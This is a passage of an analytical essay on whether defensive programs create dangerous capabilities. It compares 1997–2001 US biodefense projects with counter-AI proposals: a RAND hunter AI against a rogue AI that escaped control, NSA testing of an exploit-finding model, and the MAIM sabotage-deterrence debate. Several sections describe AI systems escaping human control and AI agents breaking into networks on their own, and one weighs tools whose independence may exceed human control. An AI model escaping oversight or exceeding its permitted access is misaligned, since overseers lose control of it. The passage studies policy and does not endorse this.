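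Huxsoll's line is clearer than anything in the directives of 1969 and 1975, and the Pentagon had to approve his testimony before he gave it. The government did not keep to that line. Enemark found that by the mid-2000s American agencies were doing or planning research in the areas it ruled out. Huxsoll himself did not rely on it entirely, since under questioning he too appeared to fall back on the program's intent.

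### What an outsider can see

Intelligence agencies have tried to avoid having to judge motive by listing observable signs of weapons work. Russia's foreign intelligence service published one such list in 1993, with signs ranging from special training for troops to vaccine stocks far beyond peacetime needs. Leitenberg remarks that the list would always have identified the Soviet program. It included unusual outbreaks of disease, such as the one caused by an accident at a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979. A smaller or more careful program would show far fewer of these signs.

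The US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center produced a more useful list in the same year. It compared a weapons facility with a legitimate one on forty points, covering money and staff, buildings and security, technical work, safety, and the handling of materials. Leitenberg thought these points distinguished a weapons plant from a drug company quite well.

A weapons plant is easier to tell apart from a drug company than from a lawful biodefense laboratory, which may also have military funding, guards, dangerous germs and elaborate safety equipment. Such a laboratory would look like a weapons plant on many of the forty points. The lists are therefore much better for exposing a fake commercial factory than for checking whether a declared biodefense laboratory is doing what its government claims.

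A single sign can make lawful work look like a weapons program or fail to reveal a real one. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, keeps foreign germs under tight security for good medical reasons. Iraq had a weapons program but no highest-security laboratories, so checking for weapons work in such laboratories would not have exposed it. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in the spread of biological weapons, had once suggested this as the best single check on a country.

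Production may be a better guide to intent than research, which can be ambiguous, because a biodefense laboratory has no need to make germs by the ton or load them into bombs. Leitenberg agrees that filled bombs, or dedicated plants on that scale, would leave no doubt that a program was offensive. One specialist told him that 50 or 100 pounds of an agent would be enough to identify such a program. Even a vaccine factory that grows dangerous germs needs much smaller quantities than an army would.

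Scale is less helpful for telling biodefense from weapons work before production starts. Enemark points out that the equipment for making vaccine in bulk could also make weapons. The Soviet Union publicly presented Biopreparat as a pharmaceutical business, and kept plants in reserve that would begin production only in the run-up to a war. When American and British experts visited three of these plants in 1993, they found an enormous capacity for growing germs, but some of the other equipment could have had civilian uses.

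Some experienced specialists would therefore look for evidence at the development stage. One proposal would treat work as banned once scientists combine an agent with a munition or a device for spreading it, even if the test uses a harmless substitute. That step comes before mass production and is easier to judge than motive. The rule would also have barred the CIA's bomb project, which the US government had approved as defensive.

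Al-Hakam, a site in the Iraqi desert, shows how hard it can be to recognize even a weapons production plant. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it made protein for animal feed there. The site covered about 18 square kilometers and had guard towers, widely scattered buildings and underground cold stores. After the first inspection, in September 1991, one team member was fairly sure it was a weapons plant, but others interpreted the same features differently. When inspectors returned in 1994, Iraq's explanations for some of the equipment did not match what they saw. The leaders of that team were still doubtful, and UN staff in New York were arguing about the site into the autumn.

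The inspectors had no filled bombs from Al-Hakam and no official record of what the plant had made. They built their case from many small pieces of evidence, including Iraq's persistent lies and its failure to back up its claim that the plant made animal feed. Richard Spertzel, the chief biological inspector, thought that if the inspectors had insisted on a single decisive proof, Iraq might never have admitted to its program.

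## What did biodefense programs build in the name of defense?

Between 1997 and 2001, American agencies secretly copied part of a Soviet germ bomb, built a small germ factory and planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax bacteria. Officials described all of this work as defensive, but an enemy trying to acquire a biological weapon would take much the same steps.

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), a front-page New York Times report, first made the projects public on September 4, 2001. Enemark warns that its three reporters, who also wrote a book on the subject, appear to be the only public source on the projects. Officials did confirm the outline, however. On the day the report appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke explained the purpose of the anthrax work and the factory (US Department of State, *Defense Department Report,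 September 4*, 2001). A CIA spokesman acknowledged "laboratory or experimental" work on what the agency had learned about biological warfare.

### The three projects

The CIA began Project Clear Vision in 1997 to study the weapons an enemy might use to deliver germs. The agency's earlier work had concentrated on the germs themselves. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, or miniature bombs, and it wanted to know how much damage they could do. Its spies first tried to find or buy a real one. When they failed, the agency paid Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, to build and test a copy. The copy lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb, and the testers used a harmless substitute for germs. The CIA ended the project in 2000.

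The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus to find out whether a terrorist group or hostile state could buy equipment on the open market and build a small anthrax plant without anyone noticing. It also wanted to know whether such a plant would give off signs that an intelligence agency could detect. In 1999 and 2000 a team bought the equipment, assembled it in the Nevada desert and ran it with harmless bacteria.

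The third project, Jefferson, began with a Russian experiment. In late 1997 Russian scientists published a description of a modified anthrax strain that could overcome Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different anthrax vaccine, and it wanted to know whether that vaccine would work against the new strain. American officials asked for a sample, which the Russians promised several times but never sent.

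The CIA then drew up plans to recreate the strain but hesitated because no report showed that an adversary was trying to weaponize it. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan in 2001. According to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the Army's main biodefense laboratory had already decided against this work because it might violate the BWC.

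Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the project in mid-October 2001 after consultations on whether it was legal, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Approves Development of Enhanced Anthrax* (2001). It is unclear whether anyone then made the strain. Clarke had said in September that no work was under way. Enemark writes as though the project went ahead, but Tucker still called it a plan three years after the approval.

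The charge of mirror-imaging applies better to Bacchus than to Clear Vision and Jefferson, which copied things that other people had already made. The Bacchus team set out to imitate an amateur enemy but gave that enemy its own skills. According to the reporters' book, the project concluded that a nation or a "bioterrorist" could build such a plant unnoticed. Leitenberg objects that professionals built the plant, so it showed what a small national program could do and is no guide to what terrorists could do.

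### The dispute over the bomb

Only Clear Vision went through a legal review by several departments while it was under way. The White House learned of the project after it had started, and some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led the review, which concluded that the project did not violate the BWC.

Officials resumed the argument after the tests ended in 2000, and this time they could not agree. According to Miller and colleagues, a State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. The CIA maintained that it had the legal authority to run such tests.

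Leitenberg places the State Department's objection earlier, writing that a legal adviser there dissented when the other departments approved the project. If he has the order right, the government went ahead over the objection of a lawyer from the department responsible for interpreting the treaty. Alternatively, the adviser may have objected both times.

In public, the government justified the research mainly by its purpose. RFE/RL (2001) reported that White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called the research purely defensive and fully in accord with international agreements. Another official told the Times that the treaty allowed protective research on munitions as well as microbes. This permissive reading of Article I fits the treaty's wording poorly.

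Intelligence officials made the somewhat better argument that the device was only a "portion" of a bomb and that nobody could have used it as a weapon. But Article I also bans "equipment" designed for hostile use, which could cover part of a bomb.

Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's interpretation a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Leonard, the former chief negotiator, told the Times that the secret research, as the reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defense. He may have thought an incomplete model did not count as a device, but the Times report does not include his reasoning.

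The two Pentagon projects had more defenders. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to “The Invisible Enemy”* reports that Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, considered both of them permissible and treated the CIA's bomb as a separate matter. Enemark largely agrees about Jefferson. He thinks the fairest reading is that copying a known threat to prepare a defense serves a protective purpose, especially since the planners intended to produce only a very small amount.

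He is less sure about Bacchus. The harmless bacteria were lawful, but he suggests that the plant itself might count as equipment designed for hostile purposes. This seems a stretch, because the treaty covers equipment designed to *use* germs, not equipment for making them. Clear Vision probably broke the treaty, but the case against the other two is much weaker.

Several former Clinton officials pointed out that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out the same three projects at the same time. A European official told Brugger much the same, and expected other governments would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefense. Few governments complained openly, though. Germany and Australia defended the American program at the treaty talks in Geneva, and only Iran and China criticized it, very mildly.

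### Growth after 2001

The Bush administration intended to expand this kind of research even before September 11. After the anthrax letters that followed the attacks killed five people, funding no longer limited the research. The administration requested $7.6 billion for civilian biodefense in 2005, more than 18 times the 2001 level. The United States had spent only about $346 million on biological defense research from 1977 to 1986.

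Douglas Lovelace, director of the Army War College's research institute, complained in his foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that nearly $30 billion had gone to countering bioterrorism within four years, with virtually no analysis of the threat. Leitenberg found that al Qaeda had apparently never obtained a dangerous germ or begun laboratory work before American forces reached its camps in Afghanistan.

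These published totals are a poor measure of how much weapons-like research the government was doing, because they do not separate threat assessment from the rest of the biodefense budget. Enemark describes most biodefense as clearly benign work, such as detectors, air filters, decontamination, training for emergency crews and monitoring for disease outbreaks.

In April 2004, after a ten-month review, President Bush signed a directive that required the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years. The department had recently set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the United States had once done offensive biological weapons research. The center began in temporary quarters, with a permanent building due in 2008. One of its four units was to study how terrorists might use genetic engineering and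 other new technology to make germs deadlier or more contagious.

In February 2004, George Korch, the center's deputy director, described its plans at a military pest-control workshop in Florida. His slides listed 16 subjects, including genetic engineering and new delivery methods. They also summarized the unit's tasks in a short list of verbs, from acquiring germs to dispersing them. Enemark comments that the same words could describe an offensive program.

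Korch's talk alarmed Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, who wrote the commentary *Biodefense crossing the line* within months of the workshop, although their publisher dates the online version to 2016. But slides are weak evidence of what a laboratory will do. A heading such as "genetic engineering" could refer to a literature review or to making a new germ, and Korch also said the center would study attacks through computer modeling.

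The clearest public limit on the center was Gerald Parker's promise that it would avoid "what-if" studies and would test an enhanced germ only if validated information indicated that somebody "may have" already made one.

This limit is weaker than it appears. Biologists around the world publish experiments that, sometimes by accident, make a germ more dangerous, and each one could count as validated information that somebody had done it. Jefferson would have passed easily, since the Russians had published their results in a scientific journal.

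Parker's promise also covered only one center, while much of the new money went elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health announced a $1.2 billion bioterrorism program in March 2002. In 2003, government-funded scientists at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that had made a mouse virus more dangerous, then showed that a combination of antiviral drugs could treat infected mice. The virus is a close relative of smallpox, so the result suggested that doctors might be able to treat even engineered smallpox.

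This was a real protective finding, and the scientists obtained it with a virus that does not infect people. They then applied the same technique to cowpox, which does, reportedly to learn how easily someone could do the same to smallpox. Mark Buller, who led the work, said it was necessary to explore what terrorists might do. Leitenberg replied that terrorists were decades away from such skill, and that Buller had only provided guidance for anyone hoping to match him one day.

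The three secret projects copied existing threats or used harmless bacteria. The cowpox experiment, done at a university with public health money, made something that nobody was known to have made before. It is therefore stronger support than Clear Vision for the charge that biodefense creates new capabilities, although Clear Vision was secret and looked much more like a weapon.

### Was this an American habit?

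Britain is a useful comparison because its scientists had similar skills and a similar view of the threat. In February 2002 a British newspaper reported that researchers at Porton Down, the country's main biodefense site, were putting anthrax genes into smallpox. Leitenberg says that the virus was almost certainly vaccinia, the one used in smallpox vaccine, and that the purpose was to make new vaccines.

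Britain's BWC declaration for 2001 described vaccines its scientists had engineered against plague, anthrax and botulinum toxin, which manufacturers could produce without growing the dangerous germs. Genetic engineering, the source of the danger in Project Jefferson, made this work safer. The available accounts of the British program mention no replica bomb or mock factory.

That is only moderate evidence that Britain had none. The United States also filed yearly declarations, but left all three of its secret projects out of them. Enemark says that he chose the American program because it is the most conspicuous, and that less open countries may have the same problems. Journalists with good sources in Washington exposed Clear Vision, and a similar project elsewhere might have stayed secret.

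India's government made a legal argument much like the Pentagon's. In July 2002 R.V. Swamy, a senior official in its defense research organization, said that India had tested some biological and chemical agents. He said that it needed small amounts to develop protection and that no convention prevented this. He did not say which agents India had tested or how, so it is unclear whether the work resembled Britain's vaccines or the American projects.

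According to Miller and colleagues, the Soviet Union and Iraq both insisted that their programs were for defense while they were producing germ weapons. Nothing in the American projects comes close to that, but the Soviet and Iraqi claims gave foreign governments good reason to distrust the word "defensive" long before they heard of Clear Vision.

Leitenberg thinks the CIA's involvement made matters worse. Intelligence services had run the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs in their early years, and in 1975 investigators discovered that the CIA had kept a collection of germs and toxins after Nixon ordered the military to destroy such stocks. Leitenberg argues that the agency could have learned whatever it needed from the many other parts of government that work on biodefense, and should not have done laboratory work itself.

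### What the projects taught

Jefferson addressed the most useful question. American soldiers were receiving a vaccine that an existing strain might defeat, and a bad result would have given the Pentagon reason to look for a better one. But no result is public, and none of the accounts of the project credits it with changing the vaccine or how the armed forces used it.

Testing the Russian sample would have been a less provocative way to get an answer than making a copy, and American officials tried to get it. When the story broke, Clarke said a Russian export commission was still considering the request. Rumsfeld approved the American copy about six weeks later. Tucker favored joint research with Russia and allies such as Britain and Canada, but he admitted that Moscow's refusal to share this strain had damaged cooperation.

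Tucker's own proposals would probably have allowed Jefferson. He wanted the president to renounce creating new, more harmful germs for threat assessment. He made an exception for testing drugs and vaccines against engineered germs that other countries had already developed, if the president authorized it after a careful review. Leonard thought research on germs or munitions could be justifiable, but that scientists should do it openly. Even Alibek, the Soviet defector, said the American work on engineered germs had to be open if it was done at all. Much of these critics' objection to Jefferson was to its secrecy.

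If the account in the reporters' book is right, Bacchus showed that governments cannot count on noticing a small germ factory from its purchases or from signs at the site. That is useful, though discouraging, for an intelligence agency to know, but the published accounts name no new detector or export rule that came out of it. Buying the equipment without assembling it would have shown whether the purchases attracted attention, and it would not have left the United States with a working plant, but it would not have shown whether a running plant could be detected.

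It is hardest to find a benefit from Clear Vision. The CIA measured how its copy performed under different conditions, which could in principle help officials estimate how many people an attack would expose. The findings remain secret, and no known protective measure followed from them. The agency had reason to be curious, because the United States had given up these weapons three decades earlier and knew rather little about how foreign ones worked. Former Soviet weapons scientists living in the United States by then might have answered some of its questions, but their recollections would have been a poor substitute for measurements.

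In at least one other case, a less dangerous method would apparently have worked. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the Army confirmed that it had been making anthrax in a form like that used in weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Staff reportedly killed much of it before using it in experiments. Leitenberg saw no reason why a harmless relative of the germ would not have worked as well, and noted that vaccine trials in animals did not need anthrax in that form.

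Huxsoll, the former head of the Army's biodefense laboratory, once said it would be "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test treatments. American researchers used to test their treatments in countries where the diseases already occurred, with the local government's agreement. These tests helped sick people as well as soldiers, but they could not show whether a vaccine worked against a strain that existed only in a laboratory.

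Tucker suggested two other approaches that would not be mistaken for weapons work. Scientists could develop drugs that act against many germs at once, and the government could fund laboratories and factories able to respond quickly to any disease that appeared. His example of a quick response was SARS, a new lung disease that spread internationally in 2003. Scientists soon identified the virus and developed a diagnostic test and a candidate vaccine.

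Enemark finds the example less reassuring. Chinese officials at first covered up the outbreak, which delayed the response, and people died in many countries. Nobody had designed the virus to escape detection or released it in several places at once, as an attacker might. Even a fast response starts only after people fall ill, but the Pentagon wanted to know beforehand whether the vaccine its soldiers had received would protect them.

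## Does countering rival AI mean building the same dangerous abilities?

A biodefense laboratory needs a new germ, or something very like it, to test whether a vaccine works against it. Most counter-AI work doesn't need such a close copy of what it opposes. An army can fool a rival's targeting software with decoys, and a power company can fix faults in its control systems without owning an AI that attacks power grids. The objection that defensive programs create dangerous abilities is most serious when a program has to enter or disable computers that somebody else controls.

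### An AI that hunts another AI

The hunter/killer AI in Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper would need most of the abilities of its opponent, an AI that has escaped human control. Vermeer assumed that the escaped AI was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe, and he considered only responses that the United States could carry out quickly and alone. Rival governments in his scenario are mainly bystanders who might mistake the response for an attack on them.

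He discussed two AI tools. One would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needed. The other, the hunter, would find the rogue system and remove it. Both would need "advanced offensive cyber capabilities" because they would have to operate inside other people's machines.

Vermeer did not see this as much of an obstacle. The rogue AI would presumably have such abilities already, so by then people would know how to build them. Gerald Parker's rule about enhanced germs relied on the same idea, that somebody else might have made them first. But Vermeer wanted options that could work at short notice. Those would have to be built before an emergency, so their builders might be the first to have the ability.

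Keeping these tools under human control is the harder problem. Vermeer introduced them as narrow systems with little or no independence, but he thought a tool that hunts a rogue AI might need as much independence as its target to keep up. Effectiveness and human control could therefore be "mutually exclusive". For the tool that uses up processing power, he treated even an off switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

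He thought a restricted hunter might still win if it had an advantage in computing power. The hunter could use whole data centers, while a rogue AI would have to break into scattered machines. He still called the AI tools highly speculative, though more promising than his blunter options, such as shutting down the global internet.

A hunter aimed at a rival state's AI would not have that advantage. The rival's system would also have data centers, engineers to repair it, and a government that could retaliate. The hunter would still need all the same offensive skills, and its designers would face more pressure to remove its restrictions. They would have less excuse for doing so, because a rival state's leaders can negotiate and be deterred.

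A hunter of this kind would be an AI model with new offensive skills that a thief could copy, which makes it about the strongest example of a defense creating a dangerous ability. Such a hunter exists only as an idea in a paper, and Vermeer mainly advised planning ahead and preventing the emergency. The Army's planned defensive agents are less worrying because their owner could restrict, monitor and disconnect them.

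### One model for repair and attack

The National Security Agency already has a model with strong offensive skills that it didn't have to build. Anthropic, a private company, announced the model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the NSA using Mythos to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials said the agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, and was looking for possible weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

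This was awkward for the Pentagon, which had banned Anthropic's products. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for assurances that the military would not use the company's AI to spy on Americans at home or to run weapons without ultimate human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. After Mythos appeared, the NSA got permission to use it on an "experimental" basis. Neither of Amodei's conditions would have prevented the use of Mythos against foreign networks.

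Senior NSA officials gave a defensive reason for keeping the model, saying that they would find it much harder to repair the Pentagon's systems without it. A senior official who had recently left the government used the language of weapons, saying that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The danger to American systems is well documented. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The NSA can justify the repairs by pointing to these intrusions, so the charge of mirror-imaging is weak here.

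The agency also did not create the model's basic ability. American experts estimated in August that China was six months or less behind in the most advanced models, so others would probably have had a similar tool soon whatever the NSA did. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that private companies are building AI, whereas only states held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War. That difference weakens the comparison made by John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, who described AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In the biodefense case, by contrast, the CIA chose to have the germ bomb built, and without that decision there would have been no copy to test.

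The NSA's tests do add something to what Anthropic made. They should reveal how well the model works against heavily protected networks, which few customers could find out. They may also turn up specific software flaws. If the agency tells the software's maker about a flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people in China. If it saves the flaw for an attack on a foreign network, Americans who run the same software stay exposed until somebody else finds it. The officials did not say how many flaws the agency had reported or kept.

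An outsider would have even more trouble judging this work than the work of a biodefense laboratory. Huxsoll could at least point to how scientists changed a germ and how much of it they grew as signs of the work's purpose. A search for software flaws is the same activity whether its purpose is defense or attack, and it produces no physical stockpile to measure. A Chinese analyst who learned that the NSA was running Mythos would have no reason to believe that the agency was only repairing flaws, and the officials themselves said it was doing more than that.

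Government safety reviews have a milder form of the same problem. In August the administration told AI companies that it would examine new models for dangers, including whether anyone could use them to break into classified American systems. The precaution is sensible, but officials who learn which models can break into American networks also learn which ones might break into Chinese networks. The review exempts open models, which users can modify and which include many Chinese products.

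The account of the NSA's tests rests largely on unnamed officials, and it describes testing and searching rather than a break-in. But tests can go further than planned, and by that summer AI agents had already broken into outside companies' networks on their own. The public evidence is enough to conclude that one agency is using the same model both for defense and to prepare attacks, but not to establish what new means of attack the work has produced.

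### The threat to sabotage superintelligence

A state that adopted "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) would have to keep the means of attack ready for years. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (a founder of Scale AI) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They worried that a country with sole control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, might develop new weapons so quickly that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. The rival could not rely on promises of good behavior.

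Other states would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to giving one country this kind of power. They might disrupt it secretly or, in extreme cases, physically damage its data centers. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from rushing to build superintelligence.

On this view, the most dangerous moment is an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. The developers could also lose control of the systems, which would give even their allies a reason to interfere.

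Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They argue that sabotage is feasible for now because data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. They want states to make the threat of sabotage more stable by discussing what would provoke an attack, agreeing on steps for escalation, and eventually inspecting each other's projects.

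MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a rival's project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison doesn't help them much, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do.

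Critics first asked what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and a state can always take one more without clearly crossing a line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, and that vague threats can also deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

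The proposed line has become less clear since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering and suggests that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may have begun. If AI is gradually replacing people in AI research, a rival would have to decide at what point too few people remain involved.

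There is also disagreement about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what it would take for the plan to deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. They reply that most projections run from months to years, and that with good inspections states could agree on an earlier trigger.

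Escalation is a more serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 nuclear policy review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who believed this might decide not to attack American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague warnings work. But if the warning keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it should also discourage China from attacking American AI, and MAIM depends on the threat of that attack being believable.

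The two sides also disagree about whether the attacks would succeed. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, partly because they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could rebuild destroyed data centers or move the work elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

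Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also questioned whether a believable threat would change anyone's behavior. A country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend money on protection and would progress more slowly. If it went on protecting its project and refused to talk, others would have "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. This is the weakest part of their answer, since a government might protect its data centers simply because its rivals had threatened to sabotage them.

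Their most general defense is that the danger comes from the race itself. States with poor information about a rival's progress might attack too early whether or not anyone had written a theory about it. This is fair, and their proposals for talks and inspections would probably reduce the danger, but it doesn't follow that the threats would too.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated rough probabilities for MAIM as a prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that also happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

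The three probabilities multiply to about 25 percent, which Delaney presented as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by his definitions, the first two steps already include such a delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. Both figures depend on one analyst's judgment, and Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

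### What sabotage would require

In one respect, MAIM clearly does create dangerous capabilities, because a threat of sabotage is worth little without the means to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja are relaxed about this. They say military hackers need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers, and that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already part of their job. If so, MAIM would add less new capability than it seems to. But it would make such preparations permanent and give each government a reason to keep improving them as the other's defenses improved.

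A country could be good at sabotaging AI projects without being able to build an advanced model. This is an important difference from Clear Vision, in which the CIA copied part of the weapon that worried it. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to try sabotage, since Russia cannot otherwise compete.

Stealing a rival's model weights is the exception, because it would leave the thief with a working copy of the system it feared. A defender of the plan, replying to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments under their article, said such theft was arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Of the actions discussed under the name of MAIM, theft comes closest to what the biodefense laboratories did.

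The need for secrecy makes a threat of sabotage hard to use. A government that showed a rival how it could disrupt a data center would help the rival fix the problem, but a threat without evidence might look like a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with small acts of sabotage as warnings. If the preparations stay hidden, they may make war more likely rather than deter it, because both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it.

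Strangely, the plan discourages states from protecting their own AI projects. MAIM works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. According to Delaney, a supporter might advise companies to build data centers in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what they were doing.

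Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. That would be very hard to do with security weak enough to reassure the Chinese government, because it would be weaker against everybody else too. A criminal who stole the weights would have the dangerous system without having to build it.

### Defenses that need little attack

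Protecting the things an enemy might attack usually requires much less offensive skill, and some protections, such as backup generators and trained repair crews, give nobody a new way to do harm. Governments can keep spare equipment, spread out important computers, secure water and power networks, and train people to carry on when systems fail. Mazarr includes all of these measures in a strategy of resilience.

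These measures also depend less on guesses about the enemy. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defenses able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would work against a rogue system, a hostile state's AI or a company trying to seize power. Nobody knows whether such strong defenses are possible. But more modest ones have the same advantage, because once a flaw is repaired, military hackers, criminals and runaway AI can no longer exploit it. For much the same reason, Tucker liked drugs that act against many germs.

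Fixing software flaws takes some skill at attack, because somebody has to find the flaws first. Like a vaccine, a fix protects only those who have received it, so an attack that no longer works on the Pentagon may still work on a hospital that is slow to update its computers. But a software maker can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes years. Knowledge of an ordinary software flaw can therefore quickly become much less dangerous, provided whoever finds the flaw reports it.

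Flaws in AI models themselves are harder to fix. Researchers demonstrated such flaws in 2014, and twelve years later Rendall and colleagues still cited extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the leading models. An attack on a model may therefore remain useful long after testers discover it.

Testing one's own AI can also create dangerous capabilities. This is hardly a concern when testers find a fault specific to one vehicle and engineers fix it. It is a greater concern when testers invent an attack that works on many models and that nobody knows how to stop. SABER, which asks for new attacks and leaves repairs to others, could produce either result.

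Hardening can alarm a rival too, as the American smallpox vaccinations could have before the invasion of Iraq. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would protect its AI projects, make them hard for outsiders to understand, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this would be risky, but it appeals to them partly because it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. China could easily interpret a heavily protected, secret AI project, unlike a protected water system, as preparation for such a victory.

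Hardening is also not enough for soldiers facing AI-guided drones, who need a way to defeat them. Frelinger and Mueller propose such countermeasures alongside steps to make AI more resilient. Much of this work would create little that is new. The decoy guns in the PLA exercise, for example, were an old kind of trick, and nobody could use them to attack a hospital's computers.

Methods that attack the software inside a weapon are more worrying, because armed forces increasingly use the same AI as everyone else. According to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A Chinese method of defeating that version might also work on the one that civilians use. Similarly, many Chinese models are open for anyone to download, so an American weapon against Chinese military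 AI could also work against American companies' products built on the same model.

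## What did secrecy do to biodefense, and is AI following?

Secrecy hid the three germ projects of 1997 to 2001 from rival governments, but also from Americans whose job was to supervise such work. Tucker writes that for about two decades after the United States joined the BWC in 1975, its threat assessment studies were unclassified, and the government described them in detailed annual reports to Congress. In the late 1990s, apparently because of growing worry about terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began doing some of these studies in secret, without telling Congress about the change.

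### What the declarations left out

The yearly American declarations to other BWC members mentioned none of the three projects. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports that the National Security Council official who oversaw chemical and biological weapons issues also didn't know about two of them, Bacchus and Jefferson. The White House therefore reviewed Clear Vision, which probably broke the treaty, but not the two projects that were easier to defend. This suggests that secrecy is a poor guide to whether officials thought a project was illegal. The Pentagon may not have told the White House about Bacchus and Jefferson simply because nobody required it to ask the White House first.

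The United States also did not declare three aerosol test chambers, sealed rooms for studying how germs spread through the air. The Army began using two of them around 1992 at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where researchers were to start with harmless substitutes and move on to dangerous germs. The third opened at the Nevada Test Site in about 1998, and its size and research program are unknown.

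The Edgewood chambers had volumes of 70 and 155 cubic meters. The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, restricts sales of chambers as small as one cubic meter. A proposed inspection protocol for the BWC would have required members to declare any chamber of five cubic meters or more. Leitenberg writes that all three American chambers far exceeded both limits, but he does not know the size of the third. The two at Edgewood were 14 and 31 times the protocol's limit.

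Few people outside a small technical community knew about these chambers, but they were unclassified, so declaring them would not have revealed an official secret.

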